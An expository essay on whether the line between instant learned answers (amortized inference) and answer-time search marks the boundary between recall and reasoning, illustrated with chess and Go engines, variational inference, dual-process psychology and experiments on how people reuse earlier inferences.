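# Amortized inference and explicit search as a boundary between recall and reasoning

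## The proposed line between recall and reasoning

Amortized inference and explicit search are two ways for a system that has learned from data to produce an answer. In amortized inference, the system learns a function from problems to answers, so most of the computation happens during training and each new answer takes little. In explicit search, the system generates several candidates for the problem at hand, evaluates them and chooses among them when the answer is needed. Many current systems do both. Chess programs search with the help of trained networks, and language models can answer at once or work through a problem at length first. It has become common to call the instant answer recall and to reserve the word "reasoning" for search, but it is unclear whether that is the right place to draw the line.

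A chess endgame with four pieces illustrates the two notions. White has a king on a7 and a queen on d3. Black, to move, has a king on c6 and a queen on h1. Queen checks on g1 and a1 both look natural, but only the check on g1 wins. The check on a1 draws because White can block it by moving the queen to a6, which also checks the black king and forces a trade of queens, leaving only the kings. White cannot answer the check on g1 this way. If the white king moves to a6, the black queen mates on b6. If it moves to a8, Black can then check on a1, because the white king is too far from a6 to recapture there. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) used this position in a study of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program built around a neural network.

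Looking up a chess move in an endgame tablebase is as clear a case of recall as any. For positions with up to seven pieces, programmers have computed the outcome under perfect play and stored it in these files. A tablebase plays without error and, in the words of *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), "effortlessly, via table lookup". It can't be used for positions with more pieces than it covers, and the seven-piece tables of that time already filled more than a hundred terabytes.

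Leela's network contains no such table. It takes any legal position as input and outputs, among other things, a policy, which is a function that assigns a probability to each possible action. The probability of action a in state s is written π(a|s). A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output through a fixed number of layers. For the position above, a single forward pass gives the drawing check on a1 a probability of 0.1065 and the winning check on g1 a probability of 0.0974. A program that always plays the most probable move therefore misses the win, as Haque (2021) explains in a thesis on the same experiments. Such errors are rare. In about 2.06 million positions with a king and queen on each side, the policy of the study's stronger network chose a move that worsened the outcome 3,075 times, about once in 670.

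The remaining way is to try moves and replies. Leela does this by Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. It judges each position with a second output of the network, the value function, which estimates how well things will turn out from there. (V^π(s) is the average reward from following policy π onwards from state s.) On Leela's scale, 0 is a draw and a number close to 1 is a sure win. The value is 0.3477 after the check on g1 and 0.0067 after the check on a1. At each step the program explores the move with the highest sum Q + U, where Q is the average of the values found beneath that move and U is a bonus that depends on the policy's probability and on how often the search has already visited the move. The bonus stays larger for the wrong move, the check on a1, but the difference in Q outweighs it, and after a few simulations the search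 favours the check on g1. With 400 simulations per move, the number of mistakes in this type of ending falls from 3,075 to 36.

When a line of play ends in checkmate, the program doesn't need an estimate, because the rules determine the result. The rules of a game are one example of a verifier, which is anything that checks a candidate answer. Other examples are proof checkers, software test suites, and learned scorers such as Leela's value function, though learned scorers can be wrong.

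Test-time compute is the computation used on a particular problem after training is over. In chess, its effect can be measured in Elo, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that one network rates 1,658 Elo when the policy alone chooses the moves and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, which take an estimated five seconds or less on a gaming graphics card. Taken at face value, that gap means the weaker player would score about one point in ten thousand games. The returns diminish, and the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points.

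The same vocabulary applies to language models. A language model is a policy over tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each forward pass assigns a probability to every possible next token. The model can answer straight away or first write intermediate text, called a chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good results), to write a long chain of thought. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) lists several other ways to use test-time compute on language, including sampling many continuations, going back to earlier partial solutions and using a verifier to guide the search. A single chain of thought makes the computation longer, but whether it amounts to search depends on what the text does.

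### The boundary claim

The boundary claim is the thesis that an instant learned answer is recall and that reasoning begins with search and checking at answer time.

The proposal's appeal is easy to see. Training had fixed the output of Leela's policy for the position above before anyone set up the pieces. The forward pass runs through the same number of layers however hard the position is, and waiting longer does not improve the result. Search chooses g1 by comparing what follows from g1 and from a1 in this position. One can print out the line of play and check it for flaws, and more time usually gives a better move. The contrast resembles the one between a pupil who remembers that 17 times 258 is 4,386 and one who multiplies it out.

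*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper on training vision-language models to answer concisely, describes a short correct answer as one for which "the expensive deliberation happened during training", with the forward pass as a cached approximation of that deliberation. It calls test-time compute "un-amortized inference", which must be repeated for every query. The paper states that it uses amortized inference as an analogy, not in its strict statistical sense.

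Part of the appeal, however, comes from the word "fixed", and a search program without randomness is fixed too. Haque and colleagues ran Leela on a single thread so that it would behave the same way each time. Under those conditions, the position and the search budget determine the searched move as firmly as the weights determine the policy's. Any difference in kind must therefore lie in how the answer comes about. A fixed function is also not the same as a table. The tablebase has an entry for the position with the two queens, whereas the network has only weights, which it applies to every position.

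### Intuition and deliberation in psychology

Psychologists drew a similar line long before such networks existed. Dual-process theories divide thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, deliberate kind. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) traces one of the first explicit versions to a 1975 account of reasoning by Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans. Daniel Kahneman later made the idea famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, using the labels System 1 and System 2, which Keith Stanovich and Richard West had coined.

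Kahneman's (2003) *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, which machine learning researchers later picked up, describes intuitive thoughts as coming to mind "without conscious search or computation, and without effort". The best-known illustration is a puzzle by Shane Frederick. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Almost everyone first thinks of 10 cents. Simple addition confirms that the answer is 5 cents, yet 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan answered incorrectly. Kahneman concludes that they had not checked their answers. This closely resembles the boundary claim, in which a candidate answer comes to mind at once and any reasoning consists of testing it.

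Kahneman also counts it as intuition when a chess master walks past a board and correctly announces, without slowing down, that White mates in three. Intuition in this sense can be accurate, even for positions the master has never seen. People acquire it through long practice, which makes effortful performance almost effortless. Kahneman finds effort the most useful sign for telling the two systems apart, and experimenters measure it by giving people a second task and watching for interference. Effort comes in degrees, and nothing in a chess program obviously corresponds to it, except perhaps the amount of computation. The psychological distinction based on effort therefore does not automatically translate into one based on search.

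The psychologists Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul objected that the features usually attributed to the two systems (fast, automatic and unconscious for one, slow, controlled and conscious for the other) do not reliably occur together. A process can be fast and deliberate, or slow and automatic. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) largely accept this observation but deny that it refutes the theory. They treat speed as only a correlate, and define deliberate thinking by its need for working memory and its use of hypothetical thought, in which the thinker separates a supposition from what is actually the case and runs a mental simulation on it. Both had by then stopped using the "System" labels, which suggest that exactly two systems lie behind the two kinds of process.

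If Evans and Stanovich are right, the slowness of search does not support the boundary claim. Better support comes from the fact that search simulates the consequences of possible actions. Their theory also resembles a chess program, in that quick processes supply a default answer and deliberate thought sometimes changes it. The theory does not settle whether a simulation has to take place outside the network, in a tree that someone can inspect.

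### The analogy enters machine learning

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) used the psychology of System 1 and System 2 to design a program that plays Hex. In this game, two players place stones on a board of hexagons and each tries to connect a pair of opposite sides. They observe that human players use intuition to choose which lines of play to study, and that this study improves their intuition. Neural networks trained by the usual reinforcement learning methods choose their moves "with no lookahead", and Anthony, Tian and Barber compare this to System 1. These networks lack anything like a System 2 to suggest better moves during training, so the program uses tree search for this. In the algorithm, called expert iteration, the network learns from the moves that search finds and then guides the next round of search.

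The idea worked well as engineering, but a strong Hex program is not evidence about human minds, and Anthony and colleagues don't claim that it is. They also don't claim that the boundary between the network and search separates recall from reasoning. They use the network to generalise what search discovers "across the whole state space", which includes positions that no search has ever examined, so calling the result recall goes a step further than the paper does.

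Later authors have come closer to taking it. *From System 1 to System 2* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, presents ordinary language models as making fast decisions without depth, and models such as o1 and R1 as closely imitating deliberate System 2 thought. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people in artificial intelligence now link fast thinking to "associative lookup" and slow thinking to multi-step reasoning, and it classes a language model's direct answer as fast thinking. But it also describes reasoning as a narrowing of probabilities that makes the correct answer more likely, a description that doesn't require several candidates or a comparison between them.

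### Three difficulties

Training can store the results of search in a network's weights. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), Leela's developers train its policy to match how often a tree search visits each move, so the instant answer in the opening example is itself an imperfect copy of earlier searches. Training a network to reproduce the outputs of a slower procedure is called distillation. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) trained a network to approximate the search of Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess engines. The resulting player reached 2895 Elo against humans in fast games on the website Lichess, but only 2299 in a tournament against engines, and it did not fully close the gap to Stockfish. It still does a small amount of search, since it scores each legal move and takes the best. Language model developers do something similar when they train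 a model on solutions found by search, which *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) treats as one of the two main uses of tree search. A defender of the boundary claim can answer that a memorised proof is still memorised, whoever first worked it out, though this is less convincing for a new position than for one that some search has already covered.

A network may also look ahead internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) notes that a Lichess account playing from a Leela policy alone achieved ratings above 2600. Strong play does not show how a network chooses its moves, so the study examined the inside of such a network, and it reports signs that the network represents future moves before it outputs the present one. This look-ahead is search only if the network also compares alternatives, and the fixed number of layers limits how far it can go. Whether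 a network on its own looks ahead is now a question for experiment, though Anthony and colleagues could assume that it does not.

The last difficulty is that search itself relies on forward passes. In the opening example, the winning check came out ahead because one learned number, 0.3477, was larger than another, 0.0067, and both came from forward passes. When such numbers are wrong, search can lead to a worse move. Haque and colleagues give a pawn ending in which White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2 against a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. The policy alone picks the winning move, advancing the pawn to d4. With search budgets of up to 1,600 simulations, the program plays a king move that only draws, because the value function rates that move higher. It settles on the pawn move only from 2,700 simulations on. If every forward pass is an act of recall, then this kind of search consists of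 many acts of recall, the rules of chess and a procedure for combining the results. Anyone who says reasoning begins with search therefore has to explain what the combining adds.

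## What amortized inference is and where it fails

Whether a forward pass deserves the name of recall depends on what training has put into the network. The word "amortization" comes from accounting, where it means spreading a cost over time, and researchers in probabilistic modelling borrowed it around 2013. The idea, as Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman put it in *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (2013), is to invest computation in advance "to support rapid online inference for a wide range of queries". Inference here means working out how probable something hidden is, given something observed. (In the AI industry the word often just means running a trained model.)

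Suppose a medical test detects 90% of the people who have a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. How likely is the disease after a positive result? That depends on the base rate p, the share of the people tested who have the disease. Bayes' rule gives

P(disease | positive) = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

which comes to about 0.79 at a base rate of 0.3 and about 0.95 at 0.7. A clinic that faces this question all day could plot the two results, draw a straight line through them and read later answers off the line. At a base rate of 0.5 the line gives 0.87, while the true value is 0.90. The clinic has replaced a calculation for each case with one function fitted in advance, at the price of a small error.

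Such a shortcut is useful because Bayes' rule, though a short formula, takes a lot of computation when the denominator has to cover many possible explanations. Dasgupta (2019), in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, gives the example of a scene with hidden objects of 1,000 possible kinds. With 26 such objects, there are 10^78 combinations to add up, which Dasgupta says is more than the number of atoms in the universe.

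### One optimization per input, or one function for all

Variational inference avoids the sum by turning the task into an optimization problem. Let x be the observation, z a hidden explanation of it, and p(x, z) the probability that a model assigns to the two together. The method takes a simple family of distributions q(z; λ), for instance bell curves whose centres and widths make up λ. It then looks for the member closest to the posterior p(z|x), the probability of each explanation given x. The direct method does this separately for each input:

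λ*(x) = argmax_λ L(λ; x), where L(λ; x) = E_q(z;λ) [log p(x, z) − log q(z; λ)]

Here argmax_λ is the value of λ that maximizes L, and E_q(z;λ) is an average over explanations drawn from q. The difference log p(x) − L(λ; x) equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the posterior, a measure of mismatch that is never negative. Raising L therefore brings q closer to the posterior without computing the posterior. *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (2019) states the per-input problem in this form and notes that running the optimization for every input takes a lot of computation.

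The amortized method optimizes something else:

φ* = argmax_φ E_x∼D [L(f_φ(x); x)]

D is the distribution of training inputs, f_φ is a function, usually a neural network, with weights φ, and L is the same as before. The direct method finds a new λ for every x, while the amortized method finds a single φ during training and then computes λ for any new x with a forward pass.

*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) extends amortization beyond probability to any problem of choosing an output y that minimizes a cost J(y; x). In robot control, for example, x could be the angles and speeds of the joints and y the torques to apply to them. If solutions y*(x) to many cases are already available, a developer can train the network f_φ to match them by minimizing the average of ‖f_φ(x) − y*(x)‖². If not, the developer can train it to minimize the average cost of its own outputs, J(f_φ(x);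 x).

The second option makes it hard to describe the result as recall, because training provides scores for the network's own attempts but no finished solutions. The network therefore has no answers to memorize the way a pupil memorizes a multiplication table. The variational objective above works this way.

### The amortization gap

One function for all inputs usually does worse than a separate optimization for each. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separated this loss from another one. Let q be the distribution that the network outputs for some x, and q* the best distribution in the same family. Then

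log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q])

The first bracket is the approximation gap, which remains even after perfect optimization because a simple family of distributions can't match every posterior. The second is the amortization gap, the loss from using one learned function for all cases instead of solving each case separately.

To measure the two gaps, Cremer and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, which encode an image as a distribution over a few hidden numbers and rebuild the image from those numbers. For a sample of images, they then replaced the encoder's output with a λ optimized for each image until L stopped improving. With the simplest family, the approximation gap on handwritten digits was 1.43 nats and the amortization gap was 1.34. (One nat of log-probability corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability.) The gaps were 3.06 and 4.22 on pictures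 of clothing, and 14.75 and 37.47 on a simplified set of colour photographs. With a more flexible family, the approximation gap on the photographs fell to 1.60 but the amortization gap was 42.12, so nearly all of the loss on these harder images came from the shared function.

In these results, the encoder fell short of the best answer on its own training images, so it was not behaving like a store of answers.

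A larger encoder helps somewhat. Cremer and colleagues found that it reduced the amortization gap from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on the digits and from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on the clothing. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) warns that an encoder with too much capacity can overfit the training set and do worse on new inputs. It recommends limiting capacity, accepting a larger gap in training to improve generalization.

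Another remedy is to do more computation at answer time. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes starting from the network's output and then refining λ for the case at hand. Tree search does much the same with the output of Leela's policy. The number of mistakes that search removed in the queen endings is, loosely speaking, a measure of the policy's amortization gap.

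### Far from the training cases

The clinic's line is accurate to within 0.03 for base rates between 0.3 and 0.7. In a screening programme, where perhaps one person in a thousand has the disease, the line puts the chance of disease after a positive test at about 0.67. The true value is 0.009, so the line is too high by a factor of about 75. The fitting would not have revealed this error, because the amortized objective averages over D, and inputs outside D contribute nothing to it. More training on base rates between 0.3 and 0.7 would improve the fit there but still leave the value at 0.001 unconstrained.

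It would be a mistake to conclude that amortized answers must fail on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the clinic had plotted the logarithm of the odds instead of the probability, where the odds are p/(1 − p). Bayes' rule then reads

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log 9

and this is a straight line. Two points fix it as before, and it is exact at every base rate, including 0.001. Both clinics had the same two training cases and fitted the same number of parameters. The difference lies in the form of the function, and from the training cases alone nobody could have told which form would carry over to the screening programme. For a neural network this form depends on the architecture and the training method, and it is usually much harder to inspect than a line on a chart.

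The direct method doesn't have this problem with unusual base rates, because it applies the same formula at 0.001 as at 0.5. But it depends on the model being correct. If the test's real false-positive rate were 20%, Bayes' rule with the old figure would give wrong answers at ordinary base rates as well as unusual ones. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* proposes a similar division of labour in the visual system, in which a fast learned mapping handles most inputs and slower inference from a model of how images arise refines the result when that is likely to improve it. This could apply to novel scenes, inputs made ambiguous by occlusion or noise, and occasions when accuracy matters more than time and energy.

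### When training pays for itself

Let T be the cost of training, d the cost of solving one case directly and a the cost of one forward pass. Amortization breaks even after

N = T / (d − a)

queries. Amos gives timings for an encoder trained on handwritten digits. It handles a batch of 1,024 inference problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while optimization from scratch needs 8 seconds to reach solutions of the same quality. If training had taken an hour, the encoder would have paid for itself after about 450 batches, or some 460,000 images.

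This count assumes that the amortized answers are of the same quality. If they are worse, the expected loss from the extra errors, e, is subtracted from the saving, and the count becomes T / (d − a − e). If e is larger than d − a, the saving never makes up for the training. A change in the kind of query can also force the developer to train again and repeat part of T.

Amortization can greatly reduce the computation a language model needs per query. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, a vision-language model trained to answer concisely used 0.41 trillion arithmetic operations per correct answer and was 69.1% accurate. A model of similar size that writes long chains of thought used about 35 times as many operations, 14.58 trillion, and was only slightly more accurate, at 70.4%. The models differ in more than their brevity, so this ratio does not isolate the effect of amortization.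 Each model also solved problems that the other missed, so the short answers were not just abridged versions of the long ones.

### Tables, caches and learned functions

An endgame tablebase also moves work from playing time to preparation. A program fills it by working backwards from checkmates, which it marks as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a position the opponent loses, and as lost if every move leads to one the opponent wins. It repeats this until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. The break-even count applies to a tablebase as it does to a network, but a tablebase doesn't generalize, and adding a piece requires a new, much larger table. If "recall" means what a tablebase does, a network that handles new positions well is doing something else.

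Between the table and the function lies caching, which keeps a partial result and leaves the rest of the calculation for later. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, treat it as a simple form of amortized inference, so psychologists use the term more broadly than the formula above suggests. Planning offers a standard example, which Dasgupta discusses. The value of a state under a policy π satisfies

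V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

where r(s) is the immediate reward, γ a discount on later rewards and P the probability of reaching each next state s′. Once a planner has the values of the next states, it can reuse them instead of following every path to its end. With few states a table of values is enough. With too many for a table, the planner can fit a function to the values it has computed, and that function also covers states it has never visited.

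The function can also contain different things. A clinic that remembers "0.79 at a base rate of 0.3" has stored an answer. The straight line is a heuristic that works for some range of questions, and the rule "add log 9 to the log odds" is a procedure that amounts to Bayes' rule. All three give an instant reply, and they give the same one at a base rate of 0.3. Dasgupta shows how a heuristic can arise from the mix of questions alone. If the base rate hardly varies among the questions someone meets, a rule that looks only at the strength of the evidence will do reasonably well on them, but it will fail on questions from a different mix.

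Training can also produce methods for solving new problems. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) sorts learning systems by what they amortize. Some amortize the starting point for a later optimization, some the rule for improving a solution step by step, and some the whole mapping from a task's examples to predictions, as a language model does when it picks up a task from examples in its prompt. In the paper's example of objects moving on different planets, a system can learn the equations of motion once and then estimate only the gravitational constant for each new planet. It would be odd to call this recall, since the new planet's constant was not in the training data.

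Dasgupta also distinguishes potential from realized knowledge. Someone who knows the rules of mathematics could in principle derive every theorem, but has worked out very few proofs. Amortization reduces the computation needed to turn potential knowledge into realized knowledge. In most machine learning, however, a network learns facts about the world and shortcuts for using them at the same time, from the same examples. So when a language model gives a correct answer at once, it is hard to tell from the answer alone whether training stored that fact or a way of deriving it.

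### Direct and amortized optimization

Writers on AI safety have generalized the contrast between tree search and a learned policy into a distinction between direct and amortized optimizers. A direct chess program needs only the rules and a lot of computation, while an amortized one needs millions of examples. With more computing time, the direct program can find moves quite unlike any it has played before. The amortized program depends on how well its learned function generalizes, and in one version of the argument, its training data limit how good its answers can be.

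How good a network's answers can get depends on how it is trained. A network that learns to match given solutions perfectly also reproduces their faults, though developers can use extra computation to produce better training examples. A network can instead be trained to minimize the average cost J of its own outputs. If it is flexible enough and its training inputs cover the cases that matter, that average is lowest when the network gives the best answer to each case, which is also what a direct optimizer looks for.

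The usual objection to the contrast is that its two sides are the ends of a spectrum, and most strong systems lie somewhere between them. Amos makes the middle precise. A fully amortized model never consults the objective after training. A semi-amortized model does, typically by starting from a guess y₀ and improving it in K steps:

y_t = y_(t−1) − α ∇J(y_(t−1); x), for t = 1, …, K

Here ∇J is the direction in which the cost rises fastest, and α is the step size. The procedure is pure amortization when a network supplies the guess and K = 0, and direct optimization when the guess is arbitrary and K is large. Other methods fall between the two, such as Leela's network-guided search.

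Even on a spectrum, a defender of the boundary claim could draw the line at K = 1, where the system first checks a guess against the objective for the case at hand. That criterion is clear, but it also applies to methods that don't search, since the steps above improve a single candidate and never choose among several. It also requires knowing where the learned function stops and the optimization begins. Mittal and colleagues point out that this division is partly a matter of convention, because a large enough predictor can absorb the computation that adapts it to a task.

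### Reuse and practice in people

Psychologists were explaining the effects of practice by stored solutions well before the term "amortized inference" existed. In 1988 Gordon Logan proposed that beginners use a general method, such as counting on to add two numbers, and that with experience they remember solutions to specific problems. On his account, performance becomes automatic once it relies on "direct-access retrieval of past solutions from memory" (quoted by Dasgupta). This tablebase model of skill explains why a practised answer comes quickly. Taken strictly, it predicts no such gain for a problem the person has never met.

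Gershman and Goodman tested whether people also reuse partial results. They told 146 online participants about an army in which the enemy was bribing officers. The general defects with probability 0.5, and every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if the officer's superior has defected and 0.3 if not. Participants answered six questions about whether one officer had defected, given what certain others had done, and rated their confidence, which the experimenters converted into probabilities. One question was whether a middle-ranking officer had defected, given the behaviour of two subordinates. A harder one was whether the general had defected, given the behaviour of the same two subordinates and a second middle-ranking officer. Half the participants answered the easier question before the harder one, and half answered it after.

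Reusing an earlier answer should have only a small effect on a later one. If all three observed officers have defected, the correct answers are about 0.84 for the easier question, about the middle-ranking officer, and 0.80 for the harder one, about the general. A participant who answers 0.70 to the easier question and builds on that answer should give about 0.76 for the harder one. Gershman and Goodman calculated this prediction for each participant. Predictions and actual replies correlated at r = 0.28 when the easier question came first, and at −0.11, which was not significant, when it came second. There was no correlation in either order for a control question of the same structure whose easier part participants had never seen. The control makes it unlikely that the correlation arose because some people give higher answers throughout, but a correlation of 0.28 leaves most of the variation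 unexplained.

A second experiment, with 134 new participants, measured response speed. The analysis included only the 103 who gave the more probable answer to the harder question. They answered that question faster, relative to the control question, when the easier one had come first. This result is less secure because general practice with the task could have produced the same gain. According to the paper's equations, the harder question was last of the six when the easier one came first, and third in the other order. Elsewhere, the paper labels it as a question that was fifth in both orders, which would remove the problem.

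*Remembrance of Inferences Past* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2018) examined what people keep from earlier inferences, using questions about everyday scenes, such as how likely a scene with a table is to also contain an object beginning with C. Earlier work had found that people give higher estimates if the question mentions typical examples ("a chair, a computer, or any other object beginning with C") and lower ones if it mentions a cow and a canoe. Dasgupta explains this as a small mental search in which people think of possible objects one after another, starting from the examples, and stop long before the influence of those examples has worn off.

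In the new experiments, participants then answered a second question that contained no examples. The distortion from the first question carried over only if the two questions were related. If the second question was about objects beginning with C or R, participants might have reused the objects they had thought of for C, or they might have reused only their estimate for C and added a new one for R. Thinking of more objects for the second question would dilute the distortion if they reused the objects, but would not change a reused estimate. Dasgupta and colleagues gave participants another task at the same time to occupy part of their attention, and found evidence that they reused the estimate. People seem to search a little, keep the result and combine it with new work, which doesn't fit very well on either side of the proposed boundary between recall and reasoning.

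The same group later proposed in *A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) that people also learn something like f_φ. They wanted to explain why people neglect base rates in some experiments and give too little weight to new evidence in others. In their theory, the brain learns a mapping from questions to probabilities. The mapping has limited capacity, and experience tunes it to be accurate on average, so it does best on the most common questions. People who have mostly met questions in which the base rate hardly varies should learn to disregard it, and the same goes for evidence whose strength hardly varies. In a new experiment, changing the mix of questions determined which of the two errors participants made, as the theory predicts. On this theory, a doctor trained only on base rates between 0.3 and 0.7 would overestimate the risk in the screening programme,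 much as the straight line does.

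## What explicit search adds to a learned policy

When a learned function gives the wrong answer to a particular case, it keeps giving that answer until someone retrains it. Explicit search can instead work on the case when it comes up, using five parts. A generator proposes candidates, a model works out the consequences of each, and an evaluator scores the results. A memory records what the program has tried, and a rule uses this record to decide where to look next. Any part may be learned or written by hand, and some may be very simple.

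### The search in AlphaGo Zero

All five are easy to find in AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). As in Leela, the network's policy is the generator and its value function is the evaluator. The model of consequences is the rules of Go, which the developers supplied. For every move a from every position s in its tree, the program stores the policy's probability P(s, a) (the prior), the number of visits N(s, a), and the average value Q(s, a).

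The tree grows by simulations, and each simulation has three stages. In the first, selection, the program starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

until it comes to a position that is not yet in the tree. The second term is the bonus U. Its sum runs over all moves b from s, and the constant c sets how much the program explores. In the second stage, expansion and evaluation, the program adds the new position to the tree and runs the network on it once, which yields a value and the priors of the moves from there. In the third, backup, it retraces its path, adds 1 to each visit count and works the new value into each average.

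Each visit to a move lowers that move's bonus and raises the bonus of every other move from the same position. The program therefore starts with the moves that have high priors and gradually gives more weight to the values it has found. After 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds, it picks a move with probability proportional to N^(1/τ). As τ approaches zero, it plays the most visited move. Visit counts are more reliable than average values because one overestimate can raise an average, while a move gets many visits only if its value stays high as the search continues. The program keeps the part of the tree below the move it plays, so the next search can reuse those results.

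### A search that reverses the policy

An example with two moves and fixed evaluations shows how the rule works. Move A has a prior of 0.9, and every evaluation beneath it returns 0.2. Move B has a prior of 0.1, and every evaluation beneath it returns 0.8. Let c be 1, and let the value of an unvisited move be 0. On the first simulation both sums are 0, and the tie goes to A because it has the higher prior. The sums then develop as follows.

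| Simulations so far | Sum for A | Sum for B | Next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.100 | A |
| 9 | 0.470 | 0.300 | A |
| 16 | 0.412 | 0.400 | A |
| 17 | 0.406 | 0.412 | B |
| 18 | 0.412 | 1.012 | B |
| 99 | 0.697 | 0.812 | B |

The program visits A 17 times while B's bonus slowly builds up. One look at B raises its Q from 0 to 0.8, and every later visit up to the hundredth also goes to B. (The program returns to A on the 150th simulation, when A's bonus has become large enough.) After 100 simulations A has 17 visits and B has 83, so the search has reversed the policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the visit shares from the prior measures the size of the change:

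0.17 · log₂(0.17/0.9) + 0.83 · log₂(0.83/0.1) ≈ 2.1 bits

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed what this hand-made rule approximates. The visit shares come close to the distribution y that maximizes

Σ_a y(a) Q(a) − λ_N · KL(P ‖ y), where λ_N = c√N / (|A| + N)

Here N is the number of simulations and |A| the number of available moves. The first term favours moves with high values, and the second penalizes departures from the policy. The penalty uses the divergence in the other direction, from prior to visits, which is about 1.9 bits in the example. The weight λ_N shrinks as the search goes on, so the policy's first answer counts for less. With two moves, λ_N is 0.33 after one simulation, 0.098 after 100 and 0.01 after 10,000.

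In the example, the exact solution after 100 simulations gives B a share of 86%, close to its actual 83% share of visits. The gap is much larger early on. Right after the 18th simulation, which first reveals that B is worth 0.8, the exact solution gives B 70%, but B has only one of the 18 visits. B doesn't become the most visited move until the 35th simulation, so a program with a smaller budget can find the better move and still not play it. Grill and colleagues replaced the visit shares with the exact solution, and this worked better than the original, especially with small budgets.

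The value function would have returned 0.8 for the position after B at any time, but the policy's output for the position on the board didn't reflect this. The search uses the rules to construct positions that are not on the board, runs the network on them, and uses the results to override the network's first answer. This is at least part of what combining many forward passes adds.

### Measured gains in Go and chess

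To measure how much search contributed to AlphaGo Zero's strength, Silver and colleagues entered both the full program and its raw network in a tournament. The raw network used no look-ahead and always played the move it considered most probable. It reached 3,055 Elo, within 100 points of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which searched with 176 graphics processors and was rated 3,144. The version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 was rated 3,739. Adding search to AlphaGo Zero's network, with five seconds per move, raised its rating by 2,130 points to 5,185. The raw network's strength also came partly from search, since it had learned from the results of earlier searches.

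*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* compares three ways of using one network to play chess. The first plays the policy's most probable move. The second applies the value function to the position after each legal move and picks the move with the best result. The third runs a tree search with 400 simulations. The comparison covers Leela and AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. A puzzle counts as solved only if every move in the sequence is correct.

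| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy alone | 1,777 | 56.1% | 4.5 ms |
| AlphaZero, all moves one step ahead | 1,992 | 82.0% | 127.1 ms |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% | 293.1 ms |
| Leela, policy alone | 2,292 | 88.6% | 4.3 ms |
| Leela, all moves one step ahead | 2,418 | 95.9% | 116.8 ms |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% | 116.1 ms |

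Tree search adds 693 points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. The researchers warn against comparing different engines directly, because the engines differ in their training and in what they know of the game's history. This matters less within one program, where the network is the same in all three rows. Leela's two slower players even take the same time per move. One uses it to look at every legal move once and the other to run 400 simulations where the selection rule sends them, and the second is 440 points stronger. (The one-step player evaluated the moves one after another, so a better implementation would be faster.)

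The gains in chess are much smaller than the 2,130 points in Go, but the two are hard to compare. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) notes that frequent draws in high-level chess compress its Elo ratings. AlphaGo Zero also had five seconds per move, far more than either chess program.

### How much search training can replace

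Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training can replace search. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks of different sizes on Hex boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saving 2,800 snapshots. For the largest board, Jones then varied the size of the search tree during play from 1 to 512 positions and looked for the ways to reach a given Elo with the least compute. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a player needed about 15 times less test-time compute to remain equally strong. This trade-off continues until the tree has shrunk to a single position and no search remains.

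This surprised Jones, who had thought that search at test time took much less compute than training. Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve the network across the whole distribution of positions. This is the difference between finding λ for one input and φ for all of them. A search can therefore use a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run and still make up for a great deal of training.

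The exchange rate between training and search relates multiples, not amounts, so which one uses less compute still depends on how often the program will play. If training takes a million units of compute and each move takes 15 units of search, ten times the training adds 9 million units and cuts search to 1 unit per move. The extra training is then offset after about 640,000 moves.

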